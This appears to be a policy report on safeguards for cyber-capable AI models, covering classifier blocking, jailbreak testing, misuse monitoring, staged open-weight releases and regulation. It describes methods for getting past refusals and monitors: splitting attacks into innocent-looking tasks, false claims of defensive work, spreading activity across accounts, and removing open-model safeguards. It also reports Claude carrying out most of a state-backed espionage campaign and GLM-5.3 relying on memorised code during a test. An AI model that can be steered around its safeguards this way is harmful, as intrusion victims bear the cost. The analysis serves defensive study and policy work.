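Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the chance of missing a dangerous request that looks innocent. It also makes small jailbreaks less serious, since someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only get an answer that was safe anyway.

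Most people who trigger the classifiers have probably done nothing wrong. At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose they triggered in exactly 5%, one session in 10,000 was malicious, and the classifiers caught every malicious one. Only one flagged session in 500 would then be malicious. If Anthropic suspended every flagged account, it would mostly punish legitimate users, so switching flagged users to a weaker model is more reasonable.

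The classifiers also affect some users far more than the average. A novelist might never notice them, but a biologist would have found Fable 5 almost useless at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company accepted this limitation to release the model sooner for other work. In August a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

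In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the design by arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos. Without the classifiers, people would have had to use Opus for everything, instead of in one session out of twenty. This is a good answer for most customers, but it doesn't help a professional whose work falls almost entirely inside the blocked area.

Anthropic later narrowed its blocking. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, the model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which most companies distribute software, because attackers more often lack the source code. Fable 5.1 also blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model.

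### How well the blocking held up

On a standard exploit-writing test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. They did so after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, so the model could do some of the work before being blocked.

People who try to evade the classifiers are a harder test. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages and go back to an earlier point whenever the system blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. With their usual safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. Anthropic also reported the following results from outsiders before the launch.

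| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |
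| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |

The bounty results are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. The public bounty and much of the other outside testing also used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5. AISI tested the final safeguards and made more progress in days than the public did in 1,000 hours, although the bounty counted only completed tasks. AISI warned against using the time it spent as a measure of Fable 5's robustness, because the work was unfinished and applying its methods to such long tasks was new.

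The dispute after the launch was partly about what counts as breaking a safeguard. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks almost immediately. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor and had reached only the safety margin or other borderline requests. The best-known jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Their attack demonstration had prompted the export controls, even though weaker models could reproduce it. The classifier had missed something it was supposed to block, but this gave attackers little that was new.

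Anthropic then trained a classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. A developer that hosts its model can repair a safeguard this way in weeks, but if it responds to every new jailbreak by blocking a wider range of requests, the model will become steadily less useful.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbeatable. It hoped to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and difficult that the company could detect it before anyone used it at scale, so this kind of blocking still needs monitoring.

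### Letting identity do some of the work

OpenAI has also loosened its safeguards for people it has vetted. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added automated monitors for suspicious activity, but acknowledged that these measures might hinder legitimate security work. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI lets approved defenders use GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Its safeguards still block credential theft and other malicious activity for these users.

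In August 2026 OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI also gave CAISI and AISI access to the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, so outsiders have had some chance to examine the company's approach.

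Vetting helps with ambiguous requests, but an employee who turns malicious or someone who steals the password can still use a vetted account to do harm, so vetted accounts need monitoring too.

### The arithmetic of catching misuse later

Saxe's proposal to offer advanced cyber abilities widely while watching for abuse depends on catching attackers before they have done much harm. How well this works depends on how often they have to use the model. As an illustration, suppose that a project needs *k* harmful sessions and that monitoring catches each one with independent probability *q*. If the operator stops the project as soon as it catches any session, the chance of finishing unseen is

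(1 − *q*)ᵏ

| Chance of catching each session | 1 session | 10 sessions | 30 sessions | 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If *q* is 10%, monitoring misses nine sessions out of ten, but only about 4% of thirty-session projects go undetected. Someone who needs a single answer has a 90% chance of going undetected, and even if the operator notices, it cannot take the answer back.

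The operator may still be able to prevent the harm. Making a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work, so the police might have weeks to act on a report. But the report has to identify the person, and closing the account would not help if the attacker no longer needed it. A blocking classifier is much better suited to this case.

Attackers can greatly improve their odds on long projects, for example by spreading the work over many accounts so that a ban removes only one. Suppose that when the operator catches a session, it has a one-in-five chance of linking that account to the others. The chance of stopping the whole project after each session then falls from 10% to 2%, and 55% of thirty-session projects succeed. To prevent this, the operator has to compare activity across accounts, using clues such as shared payment details or similar requests.

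Attackers can also break a project into tasks that look harmless on their own. If this lowers *q* from 10% to 1%, the chance of finishing thirty sessions rises from 4% to 74%. Trajectory Labs tried this approach on Fable 5.1, sending more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. In ten sessions, its testers divided the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only when a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have achieved similar results on their own. If a different company ran the second model, neither company would see the whole attack through its own monitoring.

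Refusal has some value against a harmful task split into several requests. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 took the whole conversation into account. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, the model declined later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. But it can only take account of the text it is given, and an attacker can start a new conversation or use another account. Detecting this requires records that cover many conversations.

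Slow review also makes monitoring less effective. If staff take as long to act on a warning as the attacker takes to complete ten sessions, they can act in time only on warnings from the first twenty of thirty sessions. With *q* at 10%, the attacker's chance of finishing rises from 4% to 12%. AI agents make the problem worse because they can complete a great deal of work while a person is still reading the first warning.

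The formula's assumption of independence may be its weakest point. Suppose half of all attackers use a method that the monitor never detects, while it catches the others in 20% of sessions. The average catch rate is still 10%, but about 50% of thirty-session projects now succeed, because running more sessions doesn't expose an attacker whose method the monitor can't detect. An operator should therefore test its monitoring against different kinds of attackers, since monitoring with the same average catch rate could fail completely against one of them.

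In some cases, an attacker can also do harm before finishing a project. If they attack a different victim in each session, monitoring with *q* at 10% would catch them after about ten sessions on average. That would protect most of the thirty intended victims, but not the first ten or so.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

An attack on real organisations shows both the value and the limits of monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

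The group got past Claude's refusal training by splitting the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent, and by claiming to work for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the attackers had succeeded in a few cases. They had obtained usernames and passwords, taken private data and created backdoors, which are hidden ways to get back into a system. Monitoring didn't necessarily protect the remaining targets. Some attacks may have failed because Claude occasionally invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

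Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Banning an account could not recover stolen data or close a backdoor, but victims who were warned could look for one. Monitoring had caught an attack that refusal failed to prevent, and it led Anthropic to improve its detection and develop better classifiers, which helped the company block similar attacks earlier.

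If the group had used a private copy of an open-weight model, no AI company would have had these records. The victims' security teams might still have noticed the intrusions, but nobody could have used one account's history to find and warn the other targets.

### Privacy and the need for records

A blocking classifier can check a request and then discard it, but an operator has to store data to find patterns across days or accounts. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not store their requests or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal reasons to insist on these agreements, and may be unable to use a service that doesn't offer them.

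Anthropic's June 2026 terms did not let customers of its most capable models choose zero data retention, even when they used them through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised to log all human access to the stored data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train on it. Customers in regulated industries still found the rule difficult.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes automated monitoring that looks for serious misuse over time, while the data stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which left a temporary gap in monitoring across sessions. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from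 autumn 2026.

This arrangement should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It would work less well if the customer were planning the misuse, because the warning would go to that same customer. Carefully vetting who qualifies would reduce that risk.

OpenAI is testing another approach, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal while preserving zero retention. If it works, OpenAI would learn about a suspicious customer without reading its data. But the signal may contain too little information for an investigator to tell a real attack from a false alarm, especially when most flagged users are innocent.

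### Open models on other people's computers

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can see each request and answer, so it could block misuse and keep records much as Anthropic does. But it is hard to get every host to do this. Anthropic can require 30 days' retention on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud because those companies need its permission to offer Claude, whereas a company can download and host an open model without such permission. If one host monitors strictly, attackers can move to a more permissive one.

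Suppose hosts that monitor serve 60% of would-be attackers and stop half of them. They would prevent 30% of attempts, and fewer once attackers learned which hosts to avoid. A law requiring all large hosts to monitor would make monitoring harder to avoid, but it would not reach hosts in other countries or people who run the model themselves.

A cloud company that only rents out computers has less information about how its customers use AI models. It usually knows who is paying and how much computing they use, and it may receive complaints if a customer attacks someone else's network. But it would have to inspect private activity on the rented machine to learn what the customer is asking a model. Banks that object to an AI company storing their requests would probably object to this too.

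Tracing tools could help hosts without requiring them to read every conversation. Bengio and colleagues describe watermarks that developers can embed in a model's weights, and methods for telling whether one model is a modified version of another. A host might use these to recognise a model altered for harmful purposes and refuse to run it. But it would have to examine customers' files to do this, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research.

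Chip providers are even further from the misuse. Bengio and colleagues list hardware as one place where monitoring is possible, mainly to verify the conditions under which people train or run AI systems. A chip performs much the same calculations whether a model is explaining school chemistry or helping with a weapon, so records of computing use reveal little about a person's purpose. They might reveal a very large training run, but altering an existing model can take far less computing power. The retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was far too small to stand out among ordinary customers' work.

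Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The best opportunity is with large models, because most people need rented or specialised hardware to run them. Identity checks by cloud companies could exclude some attackers and help the police trace others, even if nobody reads users' requests.

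Monitoring by hosts does not cover a copy on a private computer. The owner can turn off any logging supplied with the model and need not tell anyone how the model is used. As smaller models become more capable and hardware gets cheaper, more attackers will be able to run models without a host. To count monitoring as a safeguard for an open release, an assessor would therefore need evidence that the likely attackers cannot run the model themselves and will remain unable to for as long as it is dangerous.

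## What a staged release can and cannot show

A developer that widens access in steps hopes that what it learns at each step will help it decide on the next. While it still hosts the model, it can see what people try to do with it, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model if necessary. Casper and colleagues note that this also gives the developer time to study possible harms and change its release plans before anyone can download the weights.

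OpenAI set the pattern for staged releases in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months and published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

On 31 July 2026 Thinking Machines proposed that developers of today's far more capable models should choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Its suggested intermediate steps include monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Before widening access, developers should consider what the model can do without its guardrails, and whether organisations are ready to patch their software early and catch attacks in progress. Defences can improve while the model stays the same, so weights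 too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish later.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that while defenders prepare by working with capable models, every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly, because lessons about defence go out of date as models improve.

Hosted fine-tuning could be the most informative of these steps, since outsiders can change the model while the developer watches. Casper and colleagues expect developers using it as a release stage to put few limits on the training data, because the aim is to see what people would do with the weights. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their training examples. But if they expect to be able to download the weights in a few weeks, they might wait to avoid being watched.

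### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release two weeks after Thinking Machines made its proposal. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, but held back the weights for about two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

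Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability developed faster than it had expected. The company developed this ability deliberately, since Axios reports that it let the model practise cyber tasks during training. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that, in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, slightly above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

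At first, only selected launch partners could use the model. Z.ai said it would limit the model's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. It listed three protections: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. These were meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised testing.

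Z.ai also announced a programme called Open Source Shield, which would audit selected open-source projects and give people access to the model for defensive work. The company said its GLM models had by then found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. According to Reuters, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

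Z.ai published the weights later in August under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the company's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, though one user can download it many times. It also lists 37 compressed versions, so copies have spread well beyond Z.ai's page.

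Only one of the protections Z.ai had listed, the training to reject malicious tasks, came with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

### What testers found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already described the safeguards and security of GLM-5.3's predecessor as "mixed". On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading US systems.

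On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

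Two more tests followed in October. Irregular, an AI security company, gave the published model 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. Japan's AI Safety Institute used ExploitBench, a test Anthropic had already used. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for V8 flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
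| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: none |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Progress towards V8 exploits, average out of 16 points | 8.34 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13, at least once each | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

The gap between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance. But Mythos Preview dated from April, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3 even in Z.ai's own results. Publishing GLM-5.3 therefore gave everyone roughly the capability that Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders five months earlier, rather than the best available in August.

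Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers or governments come to distrust open weights. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) also notes the substantial commercial interests in the dispute. But Anthropic's findings about capability have independent support. Japan's score of 8.34 is close to the 8.7 that Z.ai reported, and CAISI got about 9.8 by counting the best of three attempts at each task.

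Anthropic's comparison of safeguards has less outside support. Irregular's results support it, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks. But the attacks were simulated, and the model might be more cautious about an openly criminal request. The comparison also reflects how the models were released, because only a hosted model is sure to keep its classifiers.

### How a test can miss the danger

The Japanese test nearly produced the opposite conclusion. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in the first run, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found from the records that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades exploits. After they changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, its average rose to 8.34.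 It then reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

A developer could make the same mistake during a two-week hosted stage and publish the weights because the model looked harmless. Attackers would then have as long as they liked to find better settings. Repeated attempts are also cheap, because the full set of tasks cost the Japanese testers an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours.

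Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Japanese test used V8 on its own, without the other protections in a real browser, and the model may have seen some of the known flaws in its training data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a separate test by Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This weakens the evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws in unfamiliar software, although the exploits it wrote in the Japanese test did run.

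### Attacks since the release

According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of major incidents in the weeks before 30 November, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but connects none of them to GLM-5.3.

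One explanation is that a working exploit is only part of an attack. Lambert points out that someone using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious website, and victims would have to visit it. Defenders also had a head start, having used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Attacks with a private copy of GLM-5.3 are also hard to trace, because they leave no records with an AI company. Suppose investigators could identify the model behind one serious attack in twenty. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in ten such attacks, there would be a 60% chance that nobody had linked any of them to it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence against a moderate rise in attacks, though it is good evidence against an immediate, obvious disaster.

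### What carries over to the next stage

Some of what a developer learns while hosting a model will still be true after it publishes the weights. The table shows which results the developer can rely on then.

| What the developer wants to know | What a hosted stage can show | Does it still apply to open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the model is without safeguards | A reasonable estimate, if testers can remove refusals and fine-tune the model | Yes, until attackers find better methods |
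| How many people want to misuse it | Attempts by people who accept the risk of being watched | Partly, since cautious attackers may wait for the weights |
| Whether defenders are ready | How many flaws they find and how quickly they fix them | Yes |
| Whether classifiers and monitoring work | How often they stop an attacker | No, since users can leave them out |
| Whether refusals work | How much effort a jailbreak takes | Very little, since users can train refusals away |
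| Whether protections in the weights resist tampering | Some evidence, if the stage includes fine-tuning | Partly, since attackers can try more methods |

Suppose the safeguards on a hosted model stop 90% of would-be attackers, and monitoring catches half of the rest in time. Then 5% of the attackers get help from the model and go on to use it. If the developer publishes the weights and nothing in them resists tampering, nearly all of the attackers can do so, about a twentyfold increase, even though every safeguard worked as intended during the hosted stage. Good safeguards therefore reduce misuse during the hosted stage without making the later release any safer.

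A stage may also pass without serious incidents by luck. If a hosted model led to an average of three serious incidents every two weeks, and these happened independently, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in a given two weeks. Two weeks without an incident would therefore be compatible with an average of almost three, which would become nearly 60 with open weights if they carried twenty times the risk. A stage limited to vetted partners is even weaker evidence of safety, because the partners are chosen for being unlikely to attack anyone.

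A developer cannot use the fact that safeguards were adequate at one stage as evidence that a later stage is safe if those safeguards no longer work there. This also applies to hosted releases. A trouble-free period with the vetted users of Mythos 5 would not have shown that Fable 5 was safe to offer to everyone.

### Between hosting and publishing

Some methods let users hold part of a model, or a locked copy of it, while the developer keeps some control. These methods could serve as additional stages, though they are not open-weight releases because users cannot run the whole model independently.

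One option is to split the model between the user's computer and the developer's server. The user can run or study one part but needs the server for the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. The main drawback is speed, because language models generate one token at a time and each token requires communication between the two computers. If every exchange took a twentieth of a second, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 seconds longer. Attackers might also reconstruct the hidden part or train a substitute from its outputs. Casper and colleagues say that small hidden parts are easy to reconstruct, and that nobody yet understands well how much harder this becomes as the model or its hidden part grows.

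Developers could also lock the model to particular secure hardware that runs only approved copies. This could keep a partner from passing on a usable copy, but smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised equipment. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche cases. They are similarly doubtful about giving users an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, since existing tools for this can handle tens of millions of parameters and leading models have hundreds of billions.

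Even if these methods became practical, they would have the same limitation as a hosted stage. A server that holds half the model can stop an attacker only until the developer publishes that half.

### What a useful stage would need

Before a stage begins, the developer should write down which results would justify moving to the next one, because it may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever it finds. For GLM-5.3, one condition could have been that the model gave attackers little extra help even after skilled testers had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it. The testers would have needed private access to the weights or something equivalent, since attacking the hosted service mainly tests safeguards that disappear once the weights are released. Another condition could have been that maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws the model had found.

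The developer also has to be willing to call off the release. Z.ai announced a two-week timetable before it had finished its security assessments, so a bad result would have forced it to break a public promise. Investors can add to the pressure. KrASIA reports that by late June Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. Such a company can still call off a release, but doing so would be easier if it had said from the start that it might never release the weights.

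How long a stage should last depends on what it is meant to achieve. Suppose defenders fix 5% of the remaining serious flaws each week. After two weeks, about 90% would still be open, and it would take 45 weeks to get down to 10%. A two-week stage is long enough to start repairs and run some tests, but too short to fix most of the flaws.

During a long stage, a competitor may publish an equally capable model. The developer might then reasonably decide that waiting no longer protects anyone. This argument about marginal risk can be right even if defenders are still unprepared. A developer that intends to rely on it should include it among the conditions from the beginning, and should not present the end of the waiting period as evidence that the model has become safe.

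## What laws and company frameworks require now

Z.ai chose its own conditions for releasing GLM-5.3, as most developers still do. Many of the largest have published frameworks stating which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do before releasing a model that has them. The European Union, China and some US states have added legal duties, mostly to assess risks and disclose the results. These rules mix the three views, and some treat open weights more leniently than hosted access.

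### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to setting a common limit on risk for hosted models and downloadable weights. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The limit is the same for both kinds of release, but the tests differ. Testers should allow for the access attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss followed this approach. If OpenAI hosts a model first and later decides to publish its weights, it has to review the model again unless the earlier reports still apply.

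The framework makes publishing a High model very difficult, though it doesn't forbid it. OpenAI lists three ways to argue that malicious users cannot cause severe harm: the model resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trusted people have access. Monitoring and trusted access are unavailable for open weights, and resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection if users can train refusals away. High models also need strong security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists protecting weights from unauthorised people as an element that company frameworks share. A company that considers a model too dangerous to let anyone steal would struggle to justify publishing its weights.

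OpenAI also considers marginal risk. It may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. If that developer has published its weights, OpenAI can easily meet the last condition for a hosted model, because almost any working classifier or monitoring is more protective than none. An open-weight model from OpenAI would have to resist tampering better than the other developer's model. The clause is therefore much more useful for loosening safeguards on a hosted service than for justifying an open release.

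OpenAI decides whether a model is High in biology by how much it helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline like the comparison date discussed earlier. But when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' current models, which lets it respond to what attackers can already get.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI promises to choose safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", to include safety margins, and not to deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. It also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. OpenAI can withdraw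 a hosted model if those conditions arise, but it would have to predict them before releasing open weights.

OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's Astra model was approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level.

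### Other companies' frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has taken competitors' behaviour into account since 2024. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise said that the company's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both policies treat the loss of weights mainly as a security problem.

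Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 made marginal risk part of its threshold. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that attackers could already get elsewhere would count for less. Testers also had to consider how Meta planned to release the model and how an attacker might change it. This approach suits a company that publishes weights, but outsiders could not check how Meta applied it. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against the framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one.

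The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI comes closest to a stricter test for downloadable weights, because it calls for precautions at a lower level of capability when the weights will be public.

### European law

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) summarises the duties that then apply under Article 55 as risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting. These duties are the same for open and hosted models.

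The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account the model's "release and distribution strategy", a phrase OpenAI also uses. Applied strictly, this commitment would rule out an open release that depends on refusals, because fine-tuning removes them so easily. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open weights and instead encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

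The Code lets developers do less work on a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has a heading for these "similarly safe or safer models". The Code also lifts its requirement to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download. This exemption relies on marginal-risk reasoning but applies only to security, so a developer still has to assess what its own model could do after release.

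The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order works well for a hosted model, but it would not disable existing copies of an open-weight one.

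The law also doesn't easily apply to people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its developer only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law may still apply to what the person does with the altered model.

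### US states and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model before deploying it. TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era* also lists incident reporting, whistleblower protections and fines of up to $1 million per violation among the law's provisions. Under the law, deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so these duties also apply when a developer publishes weights. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so two developers could comply while accepting very different risks.

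SB 53 limits one kind of marginal-risk argument. A developer may disregard the danger from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can get it from a textbook or another source that is not a foundation model. Foundation models are the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek make, so an open-weight developer cannot use this exception simply because DeepSeek has already published a model that gives the same answers.

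New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, and it requires published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026 that also requires incident reports.

China requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025. The 2023 measures that require it cover both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* finds that they focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for new dangerous abilities. The duties fall mainly on whoever runs a public service in China, so they do little about a foreign user who downloads the weights.

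The table compares these rules with US export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

| Rule | One limit for all releases? | Does release mode matter? | Does it allow for tampering? | Can safeguards relax when rivals release similar models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes: "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Yes: "releasing weights" can require a new review | Yes, through fine-tuning tests | Yes, on three conditions |
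| Anthropic | Based on capability | Little, as the policy mainly concerns hosted models | Mainly as a result of theft | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Based on capability | Little | Mainly as a result of theft | Possibly, as its measures may depend on others' |
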